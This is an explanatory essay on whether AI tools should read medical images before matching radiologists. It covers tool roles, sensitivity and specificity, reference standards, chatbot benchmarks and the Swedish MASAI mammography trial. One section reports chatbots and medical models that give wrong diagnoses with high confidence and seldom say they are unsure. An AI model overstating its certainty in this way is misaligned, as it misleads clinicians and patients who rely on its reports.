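# Should AI tools read medical images before they match radiologists? The evidence, clinical validation and liability

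## What do AI reading tools do, and what would matching an expert mean?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, MRI scans, CT scans (X-ray pictures that a computer assembles into slices) and mammograms (X-rays of the breast). A radiologist, a doctor with specialist training, interprets the image and writes a report for the doctor who requested it, who then acts on it. Since the early 2000s, companies have sold software that does part of this interpretation. Newer programs use machine learning, in which a developer gives the program many past images with known diagnoses and the program adjusts itself until its output fits those diagnoses. More than three-quarters of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale are for radiology, according to *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist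 Workforce*, by the Stanford radiologist Langlotz (2025).

A reader is a person or program that interprets an image. A reader has expert parity if it interprets a defined kind of image at least as accurately as qualified radiologists do in ordinary practice. Doctors, regulators and makers disagree about whether hospitals should use AI readers that have not reached expert parity. Taking a side requires knowing which job the tool does and which human reader it is compared with, and both vary a good deal.

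### From scan to report

Suppose a doctor orders a chest CT for a patient whose cough will not clear. Someone chooses the scanner settings, the scanner takes its measurements, and a computer turns them into pictures. The pictures go to the hospital's image archive and join a queue called the worklist. Eventually a radiologist opens the scan, compares it with older ones, dictates a report and signs it. If the scan shows something dangerous, someone also reports it by phone.

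AI can be used at nearly every step of radiology. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review from May 2026, divides the work into nine stages, from choosing the scan to follow-up. Some AI programs choose scanner settings or sharpen the pictures without interpreting them. Five roles involve reading the image.

The oldest function is marking a region, known as computer-aided detection (CADe). The software puts a box or a heat map over a spot, and the radiologist decides what the spot is. One current example, DeepHealth's Chest XRay, detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The FDA cleared it in September 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

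Some software also rates how suspicious a finding is or suggests what kind of lesion it might be, which is called computer-aided diagnosis (CADx). The US rule for such software in cancer, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinician. It also requires the maker to show that radiologists read better with the tool and to report how accurate the tool is when it reads images alone (standalone accuracy). A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

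Marking and scoring tools are both reader-assist tools: a radiologist sees the output and may accept or reject it.

A triage tool sorts the worklist, for example by moving a chest CT with a probable blood clot ahead of routine ones. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines the American version narrowly, as software that prioritises urgent images and passes on no other information from its analysis. A second kind, used in European breast screening, determines how much human reading an image gets. Most programmes there use double reading, in which two radiologists interpret every mammogram, but the software can send low-scoring ones to a single radiologist.

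Drafting a report is the newest role. Software of the same general type as chatbots takes in the whole image and writes the findings in sentences, which the radiologist corrects and signs. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported in June that the FDA had authorised none of these tools, although some US practices were already using them in research studies. Two of the leading products, from Aidoc and Harrison.ai, were still investigational at the end of November. South Korea's regulator moved faster, approving a chest X-ray drafting tool, M4CXR, in June 2026 (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*).

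The last category is autonomous reading, where the tool issues the result and no radiologist looks at the image. The Berlin company Vara credits IDx-DR, which checks for eye disease in people with diabetes, as the first autonomous tool in diagnostic imaging. Vara's own software now has European certification to report clearly normal screening mammograms by itself. The technical difference between drafting and autonomous reading can be small, because a drafting tool becomes autonomous if its reports no longer need a radiologist's signature.

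Several of these tools may process the same scan. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT with a suspected lung nodule that is processed by three tools, each with its own definition of "urgent". One writes its findings into the image archive, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and the third needs a separate login.

The consequences of missing a tumour depend on the tool's role. With a US-style triage tool, the scan waits its ordinary turn and a radiologist still reads it. With a marking tool, the radiologist reads the scan without a box around the tumour, and may look less carefully than they would have without the software. If the tool reports alone, the patient gets a letter saying that nothing was found.

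### Counting the errors

An invented example shows how accuracy is measured. A programme screens 10,000 people for a cancer that 80 of them have. Its reader has a sensitivity of 75%, meaning that it correctly flags 75% of the people who have the cancer, so it finds 60 cases and misses 20. Its specificity is 97%, meaning that it correctly clears 97% of the 9,920 people who do not have the cancer. The other 3%, about 298 people, get a false alarm. The programme therefore calls back 358 people for more tests, a recall rate of 3.6%, and about one in six of them has the cancer.

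A realistic sensitivity for a good human breast screening programme is roughly 70% to 74%. In a large Swedish trial, reading by two radiologists without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5% (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* quotes figures showing that Germany's screening programme detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

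The percentage of correct answers isn't a useful measure here. The reader in the example classifies 96.8% of people correctly, but a program that cleared everybody without looking at the images would get 99.2% right.

Most AI readers do not output "cancer" or "no cancer". They output a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the tool flags an image. That threshold is the operating point. Moving it trades one kind of error for the other, as in this continuation of the invented case:

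| | Strict threshold | Original threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 97% | 94% |
| Cancers found | 52 | 60 | 68 |
| Cancers missed | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| False alarms | 149 | 298 | 595 |
| Recall rate | 2.0% | 3.6% | 6.6% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the original one finds eight more cancers but adds 149 false alarms, or about 19 per extra cancer. Finding the next eight adds about 37 false alarms per cancer. Only the threshold changes between the columns, so a claim that a tool "has 85% sensitivity" means almost nothing without the matching specificity.

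The right threshold also depends on the tool's role. An autonomous tool that only clears obviously normal mammograms needs a very low threshold for flagging one. Suppose a low threshold flags 78 of the 80 cancers and half of the healthy people. Using it to decide whom to recall would bring back far too many healthy people, but using it to decide which mammograms a radiologist need not read would clear 4,962 of them, including two with cancer.

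Researchers often summarise a tool's performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen image with cancer a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is set sensibly. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In 2023 they ran Google's mammography AI at two British screening services without letting its output affect anyone's care, using a threshold chosen from older data. The AUC remained high, at 0.98, but the tool would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team reset the threshold,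 the tool's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human rates.

### Not worse by more than a margin

A study that compares a tool with radiologists usually aims to show non-inferiority, meaning that the tool is not worse than the radiologists by more than a margin the researchers fixed in advance.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening in which AI software sorted mammograms to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious regions for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round. Gommers and colleagues set a margin of 20%, so the AI group would pass only if the data ruled out a rate 1.2 or more times that of the double-reading group. They counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of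 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios compatible with the data after allowing for chance, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed because the upper end of that range was below 1.20. It would have failed if the upper end had been 1.25, even with the same ratio of 0.88.

The trial showed that AI is unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than a fifth. It did not show that AI reduces them, because the range includes 1 and values above it. Deciding whether a fifth is a tolerable worst case requires a judgement about patients that can't be made from the statistics.

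Margins deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Kelly and colleagues used one of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, measured against the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Five points of sensitivity in the invented programme is four cancers. Five points of specificity would take it from 97% to 92%, and from 298 false alarms to 794. A tool could in principle pass that test while more than doubling the number of healthy people called back. (Google's tool came nowhere near the limit: its specificity on the historical mammograms was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the first reader.)

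Finding no statistically significant difference between an AI tool and radiologists does not show that they perform equally well, because a small study can miss a real difference. *Dual-low spectral CT pulmonary angiography*, a 2026 study that did not involve an AI reader, compared two ways of scanning for blood clots in the lung. One method showed clots in 53.7% of patients and the other in 38.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had no preset margin for judging equivalence, and it rightly warns against reading the result that way.

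### What counts as the truth

These figures all depend on knowing which patients had the disease. The evidence researchers treat as the truth, called the reference standard, might be a biopsy, several years of follow-up, or just the opinion of other radiologists. The choice of standard can change a tool's measured accuracy far more than any improvement in the software.

The clearest example is the Google study, which used mammograms from 115,973 women whom five British services screened in 2015 and 2016. The researchers followed the women for 39 months. Counting only the 876 cancers that screening found at the time, the tool's sensitivity was 91.3%. When the researchers added 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next screening round, sensitivity fell to 54.1%, because the tool had flagged about 800 of the original 876 but only about a quarter of the rest.

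The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% on the longer list, so the drop does not make the tool bad. The short list favours the radiologists because it consists of cancers that radiologists found. Two readers who together decided which cancers go on the list can hardly miss many of them, and if the software spots a tumour they overlooked, that counts as a false alarm.

Some cancers on the longer list were not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, published in August 2026, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged 41% to be true negatives, with nothing visible at the time, and 17% to be outright misses. The rest showed faint signs. So no reader could score 100% against long follow-up, and a low score alone does not show carelessness.

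The standard can also hide or exaggerate progress, depending on which cancers it counts. A Norwegian study from January 2026, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of one mammography tool. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. The two versions gave that score to nearly equal shares of interval cancers, 44.5% and 45.0%.

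Outside cancer screening, the evidence is often thinner. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) tested an Aidoc tool that looks for unexpected lung clots on CT scans at a London hospital trust. Of the 5,042 scans, specialists re-read the 93 that the tool had flagged and a random 107 that it had not. To calculate accuracy on the whole set, the researchers assumed that the other 4,842 scans, all cleared by the tool, were free of clots. They said they lacked the staff and money to re-read them. Any clot in those scans therefore counted as a correct all-clear, which can only raise the measured sensitivity.

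Drafting tools are harder to evaluate, because a report is prose and may mention dozens of things. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a preliminary company study of Aidoc's First Read, in which specialists rated more than 20,000 reports without knowing which ones radiologists had written with the tool. On CT, they found discrepancies likely to matter to the patient in 2.4% of the reports written with it and 4.4% of the others. The reference standard was another radiologist's agreement, so a tumour missed by both the original reader and the reviewer would not count as a discrepancy.

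The standard may also contain more errors for some groups of patients than for others. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 work on evaluating medical AI, points out that where doctors have underdiagnosed a group, a tool that misses the same cases will look accurate, and one that finds them will look wrong.

### Three meanings of "before"

When people say that hospitals should or should not use AI "before it matches experts", they can have three different situations in mind.

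In one case, studies have shown that the tool reads worse than radiologists. This is true of some drafting software for parts of the job. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten models that draft reports, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, though models vary a lot. A tool that reads worse than a radiologist can still be useful. If a radiologist in the invented programme finds 64 of the 80 cancers and the software finds only 60, but eight of those 60 are ones the radiologist missed, the two together could find 72.

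In another, nobody knows how well the tool reads, because the evidence is missing or weak. Drafting software is again an example. A draft can mention thousands of possible findings, and Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing each of them would be "infeasible". *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that the company's drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That figure comes from the company's internal validation and covers 14 kinds of finding. The tool may be excellent or poor on the others. Using it therefore means accepting a risk of unknown size rather than a known shortfall.

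A tool can match radiologists on test images before anyone has shown that it does so on the patients and machines of an actual clinic. Google's mammography AI was in this position in 2023. It had outperformed the first reader on old mammograms, but it recalled far too many women when it was used on new ones. Test sets also differ from practice by design. In a reader study, several radiologists read the same cases with and without a tool. According to slides from a National Academies meeting, such a study might include 30 cancers in every 100 cases, while real screening has four to seven in every 1,000. With 30% cancers, more than nine in ten of the hypothetical reader's flags would be correct, compared with one in six in its screening programme. Radiologists may also behave differently when no patient depends on the answer, according to the same slides.

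A clinic can answer doubts about local performance by running the tool silently for some weeks, as the two British services did. A trial that short would do little to test a drafting tool whose rarer findings may not come up in a year.

### Matching whom?

"Expert" is just as ambiguous. The definition of expert parity uses the average radiologist, which is the usual standard, but there are higher and lower ones.

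The most demanding standard is to match the best specialists, who have read little except mammograms or brain scans for years. European recommendations from August 2025, *ESR Essentials*, cite a mammography tool that, reading alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. It was better than the typical radiologist in those studies but worse than many others. Given that result, a patient at a small general hospital could reasonably prefer the tool, while a patient at a leading cancer centre could reasonably prefer the radiologist.

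How well an average radiologist performs depends on how one measures it. *ESR Essentials* also summarises a review of sixteen studies, in which AI had a clearly higher AUC than radiologists on ordinary digital mammograms in reader studies (0.87 against 0.81). AI performed about the same as radiologists when researchers compared it with the decisions they had originally made in everyday screening. One plausible explanation is that radiologists do worse on test images than at work, which would make AI look better by comparison in reader studies. AI may also be compared with a team of radiologists. MASAI compared its AI arm with two radiologists reading every mammogram, a higher standard than the single reader that is usual in the United States.

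Many images are read less accurately than the average radiologist would read them. The radiologist may be at the end of a long shift, and the Harrison.ai announcement cites research linking long shifts and heavy workloads to more errors. The radiologist may also be working outside their specialty. Langlotz gives the example of a bone lesion in the upper arm that happens to appear on a chest X-ray. In an emergency department at night, the first person to interpret the image may not be a radiologist. A tool that is less accurate than a rested specialist could still be more accurate than any of these readers, but it would have to be tested against them to find out.

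Finally, the alternative to an AI tool may be that nobody reads the image. This happens in regions that have scanners but too few radiologists. It also happens in well-staffed hospitals, because radiologists do not look for everything. Langlotz mentions software that measures calcium in the heart's arteries on chest CTs taken for other reasons, or bone density on chest X-rays, neither of which radiologists generally report. Matching an expert is not the relevant standard for those tasks, since no expert was going to do them. In the invented programme, if nobody would otherwise read the images, a tool with 75% sensitivity finds 60 cancers that would have gone undetected until they caused symptoms. It also produces 298 false alarms that someone has to follow up.

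So whether a tool is good enough to use depends on its role and on the reader it would replace or assist. To form a position on AI-drafted chest X-ray reports, the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology consulted 20 specialists, who tried the software on 60 cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*. The blogger jryoungw's summary, *AI 기반 판독문 생성* ("AI-based report generation"), lists six clinical settings, including emergency rooms, intensive care and the screening of healthy people. The panel reached a favourable consensus only for screening. It considered the drafts reliable in that setting and their use appropriate in hospitals that have radiologists, provided a radiologist checks every report.

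## How accurate are radiologists and AI tools when each reads alone?

Radiologists make mistakes often enough that matching their accuracy is a lower standard than most patients would guess. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review, cites two error rates from Leonard Berlin, who has published extensively on these mistakes. Radiologists get 3% to 5% of imaging studies wrong in day-to-day work, but the average is 30% when researchers re-examine old imaging studies.

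### Why the human error rate is both 4% and 30%

Radiologists' reported error rates differ mostly because studies use different mixes of images. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports an error rate of about 4% in ordinary practice, where radiologists read both normal and abnormal scans. An early study by Garland found an error rate of 33%, but it counted only films with an abnormality and used expert consensus as the correct answer.

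Both figures could describe the same radiologist. If one film in eight is abnormal, and the radiologist misses a third of those and makes no mistakes on the normal ones, the overall error rate is about 4%. (The often-repeated estimate of 40 million radiology errors a year is just 4% of a billion studies. Nobody counted them.)

Hindsight also affects reviews of old images, because a tumour that is easy to see once you know where it is may have been very hard to find. In a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues, radiologists looked again at earlier mammograms of women who had since turned out to have breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did. The 41% is the fairer estimate of what a careful colleague would have caught. In a 1983 study of lung cancer screening, 90% of the tumours were reported to be visible in retrospect on older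 X-rays, in one case 53 months older.

Hospitals more often compare a first report with a second radiologist's. In pooled results cited in *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (2025), the overall disagreement rate was 7.7%, and the rate of disagreements serious enough to affect treatment was 2.4%. The serious rate was 0.8% for head CT scans and 2.8% for chest CT scans. Earlier studies of trauma patients transferred between hospitals found disagreement in up to nearly 20% of cases.

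Trainees do worse. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants checked 993 urgent CT and MRI reports that trainees had written on call. They disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, and 5.6% had discrepancies large enough to alter care. There were about seven discrepancies per overnight shift.

These are rates of disagreement, which are not quite rates of error, since the second reader may be the one who is wrong.

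Radiologists can be far less accurate on individual tasks than the averages suggest. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* includes a Dutch study from 2001 in which radiologists looked for lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays. Single readers had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. Two readers working independently had a combined sensitivity of 46% and specificity of 87%. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports error rates from 13% to 90% across academic studies, depending on the conditions and on what counted as an error.

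Comparing an AI tool's accuracy in one study with a radiologist's in another is not very informative. The two have to read the same images and be judged against the same reference standard.

### Tools built for one disease

The strongest evidence comparing AI tools and radiologists reading alone is for mammography. On older British mammograms, Google's tool found more cancers than the first reader, but its specificity was slightly lower.

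Of the 2,001 cancers found over the whole follow-up, the tool flagged about 208 more than the first reader did. It also raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms, or about five per extra cancer. The first reader averaged about six false alarms for each cancer found, a rate the programme already accepted. The result therefore counts as parity or better, even though the tool's specificity was lower.

Two limits apply. The comparison was with one radiologist, while these programmes use two, and the tool's threshold needed resetting for current patients.

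Some narrow tools do things that radiologists do not attempt. Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, has built programs that look for cancer on plain CT scans, which are taken without the injected dye that makes organs stand out. One, PANDA, looks for pancreatic cancer, which radiologists do not search for on plain scans because it is nearly invisible there. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) ("Hinton was wrong!"), a strongly promotional Chinese article, reports that PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed among 20,530 people. A similar program for bowel cancer found five missed cases among 27,433. These counts show that the software detects something real, but without the number of false alarms they are little evidence of how well it reads.

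### One program for the whole abdomen

A tool for a single disease takes two or three years to build, and a patient with stomach pain might have any of a hundred conditions. In September 2026, DAMO Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital published RADAR in the journal *Science*. RADAR is a single program that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings in 18 parts of the body.

The developers' summary, *RADAR*, describes training the software on more than 400,000 scans and the reports radiologists had written about them, without anyone having to outline tumours by hand. The software first separates the organs, then matches each one to the sentences in the report that describe it. Earlier attempts that matched the whole scan to the whole report tended to miss small lesions among the normal tissue. RADAR compares a new scan with one description that includes a finding and one that doesn't,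 and scores which fits better.

In internal tests on 39,160 examinations, the AI tool had an average AUC of 0.913. Its average was about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans covering 17 urgent conditions. In two groups of patients with pathology-confirmed diagnoses, its AUC for four cancers ranged from 0.891 to 0.984.

The study compared RADAR with radiologists on scans from 300 patients. The Paper's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 11 senior and 15 junior, read the same scans. RADAR's average performance was better than that of all 15 juniors and eight of the seniors, while the other three seniors did slightly better than RADAR.

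That result is impressive, but I would call it near parity rather than parity. In a clinic, the radiologist also has the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests. An average over 146 findings can hide a bad score on any one of them, and with 300 patients, many findings may have appeared only a few times. A program trained on radiologists' reports also has little chance to learn about lesions that radiologists habitually leave out.

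### Reports on chest X-rays

Tools that draft whole reports are harder to place, because few studies put the software's reports and radiologists' reports through the same test.

Harrison.ai's *Domain beats generalist where it counts* cites a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* that compared four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. Radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, accepted up to 75.5% of the reports from the company's own system, Harrison.Rad 1, and between 16% and 57% of those from the others. Radiologists do not accept all of each other's reports either, as the second readings show, so without an acceptance rate for human reports on the same 212 images, we cannot tell whether Harrison.Rad 1 did better or worse than radiologists.

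Tests run by the makers of AI tools have different weaknesses. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses a set of 105 X-ray cases with 497 questions, some taken from a public teaching atlas that the US National Library of Medicine has since retired. General-purpose models may well have seen such images in training. On one of the report's measures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came last with 31.9%. Harrison.Rad's maker suggests this may be because Claude's answers did not follow the usual radiology format, in which case the score partly measures style.

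### Radiology's Last Exam

Patients and doctors also give scans to ordinary chatbots, which nobody has certified to read them. Researchers at Ashoka University in India surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found that they widely used chatbots for difficult cases. The same group then built the best-known test of how well chatbots read scans.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 hard cases that two experienced radiologists chose from a collection contributed by radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Each case had a single diagnosis that the image alone could establish. The 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays were kept private so that companies could not train on them. Readers saw each image without any patient history and named one diagnosis. They earned one point for an exact answer and half a point for a partly correct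 one.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two months after the first results, and Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested it on the same cases in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

| Reader | Tested | Score on the 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, average of three runs through Google's developer interface | November 2025 | 57% |
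| Gemini 3 Pro, one run on the web | November 2025 | 51% |
| Four radiology trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

GPT-5's errors in the first round were far off. One image showed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 overlooked it, described cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. On a chest X-ray, it listed the signs of over-inflated lungs and then called the image normal. At its highest reasoning setting, it took 66 seconds per case instead of 10 but scored only 26% instead of 25%.

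The claim that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the trainees is somewhat doubtful, because the trainees' overall score of 45% in the first paper conflicts with its breakdown by type of scan. The breakdown gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average about 56% when weighted by the number of cases, and no weighting could give 45%. If 56% is correct, Gemini 3 Pro scored below the trainees when used on the web and about the same as them through the developer interface. Either way, it scored far below the qualified radiologists.

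The second version came out in mid-2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The main change was to the scoring, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each answer now comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. At high confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses as many. "I don't know" is allowed and scores zero.

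For example, suppose a right answer at full confidence earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, which fits the maximum of 2,000 for 200 cases. One reader answers 100 cases at full confidence, gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and scores 200 points. A second reader gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. The second reader scores 400 points, twice as many as the first, with fewer correct answers.

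The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On the invented scale, a reader who answered everything at full confidence would need to get 75% of cases right to match the radiologists and 69% to match the model. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, nearly equal to the radiologists'.

In less than a year, the best chatbots went from 30% correct diagnoses, against 83% for radiologists, to nearly matching radiologists, though on a different set of cases. By mid-2026, the main difference was the wrong answers that the chatbots had rated as certain. Stronger models have come out since, so 758 should be read as a score for that summer's models.

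### Confident and wrong

Confidence ratings matter even when two AI tools are right equally often. A radiologist could check only the cases a tool marks as doubtful, provided its mistakes are among them. If the tool gives wrong answers the same rating as right ones, the radiologist has to check everything, and the tool saves much less work.

Several leading commercial models failed in this way on the second exam. The freely downloadable models and those trained specifically for medicine did worse. The Decoder reports that many of them attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium to high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at passing doubtful cases to a human.

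In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) had a small version of MedGemma, Google's model for medical text and images, write findings for chest X-rays and rate its confidence in each sentence from 0 to 10. The radiologist's original report supported about 43% of all the sentences and 45% of those rated 10, so the rating was almost useless for identifying which sentences the report supported.

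The researchers then trained the model with rewards for confidence ratings that matched its accuracy. Before the training, it gave a 10 to 1,379 of 6,131 sentences, and afterwards to only 53 of 6,317. The original report supported 64% of those 53, which is an improvement but still leaves more than a third unsupported. When three clinicians rated 50 of the reports, the correlation between their ratings and the model's confidence rose from 0.07 to 0.27, which is still weak. The training did not change the quality of the reports.

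### Hard cases and ordinary lists

Radiology's Last Exam contains only difficult cases, and its developers acknowledge that this makes it a poor guide to routine work. Testing only on difficult cases can make accuracy look higher or lower than it would be in routine work.

The same models do much better on an easier, multiple-choice test, where they only have to pick out the right answer. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions about images of the brain and nervous system from the public website Radiopaedia. Expert neuroradiologists scored 91.5%. GPT-5 scored about 68%, which was 23.6 points lower but more than twice its score on the Last Exam.

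AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes another quiz-based test, which compared several models with two senior radiologists on daily cases from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on this kind of quiz, according to a 2025 study that Datta and colleagues cite, and its score was not statistically significantly different from the experts', though the comparison was small.

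The choice of cases also affects the human score. Two radiologists chose the Last Exam's cases and kept only those where the image settled the diagnosis. This would have excluded cases that radiologists can't diagnose, but not those that only chatbots get wrong. Some of the gap between 83% and 30% must come from this, though I doubt most of it does.

An ordinary list has the opposite bias, since rare diseases barely affect the total. Suppose 1% of scans are hard. A tool gets 98% of the routine scans and 30% of the hard ones right, while a radiologist gets 97% and 83%. Over 10,000 scans, the tool is more accurate overall, with 268 mistakes to the radiologist's 314, but it gets 70 of the 100 hard cases wrong and the radiologist only 17. The tool would rank first on everyday scans and second on a test of hard ones, and both rankings would be correct. Which ranking matters more depends on how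 much worse it is to get a hard case wrong, and that varies by disease.

Everyday reading is also harder than the exam in some respects. Each exam case shows one image with one diagnosis, while a real abdominal CT has hundreds of slices and may show several problems, and the radiologist compares it with previous scans.

### Where tools have reached parity

In breast screening, AI tools match a single radiologist, at least on past mammograms where years of follow-up show which women had cancer. That is a sufficient comparison for a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, but it doesn't show that a tool alone matches two radiologists.

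AI is close to matching radiologists on abdominal CT. RADAR outperformed most radiologists when both worked from the images alone, but it is not yet known whether it would still do so if the radiologists also had the rest of the patient's record.

None of the studies above scored human and machine chest X-ray reports side by side, so it remains unclear how the two compare. On head CT, a tool would have to be unusually accurate to match radiologists, who disagree seriously on only 0.8% of scans. At that rate, 1,000 scans would contain about eight serious disagreements, so a study would need many thousands of scans to show that a tool is as good.

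By mid-2026, general-purpose chatbots had nearly caught up with radiologists at naming the diagnosis from a single difficult image, but they were still behind when confident mistakes counted against them. There is no evidence here that they match a radiologist at reading a complete examination with nobody checking.

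## What have trials found when radiologists read with AI?

Most hospitals that use AI tools leave a radiologist in charge of the result, so patients depend on how well the radiologist reads with the tool. The tool's accuracy on its own does not determine this, because a radiologist may dismiss a correct flag, accept a wrong one, or read a scan faster and less carefully when the software has rated it low risk. To measure the effect, researchers must have radiologists read real patients' images with and without the tool and then follow the patients.

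Trials have tested radiologists reading with AI most thoroughly in breast screening. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors spot abnormalities comes from mammography and from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI, the trial with the 20% margin for interval cancers, ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists.

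In the AI group that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten mammograms, including those classed as intermediate risk, had a single reader. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall any woman whose mammogram was in the top 1% for risk, unless the flag was obviously false.

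| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women while doing 44% less reading. The 76 extra cancers came with only seven extra false alarms. Lowering a threshold normally adds many more false alarms than that. In the invented programme, it added at least about 19 for each extra cancer. So the radiologists using AI seem to have become better at telling cancer from harmless tissue, as well as recalling a few more women.

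The radiologists recalled only about 255 of the 655 women the software ranked in the top 1%. Recalling all 655 could have added up to 400 false alarms, an increase of about half.

The 44% reduction in readings saved relatively little labour. Reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to a Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. At that speed, the 48,444 readings that MASAI avoided would have taken 400 to 800 hours across four sites and 20 months, less than a third of one full-time radiologist's hours over that period. The Norwegian researchers estimated that even halving the reading would have only a low to moderate effect on a breast centre's workload, because its radiologists spend much of their time on women with symptoms.

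The benefit also grew during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Subtracting these from the final totals gives 94 and 59 for the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the software better and come to trust it more. With counts this small, chance could also explain some of the increase.

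### What the interval cancers show

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if early detection helps the women concerned, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers.

The AI group passed the non-inferiority test for interval cancer rate. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For 100,000 women, the data are therefore consistent with anything from 70 fewer interval cancers to 28 more.

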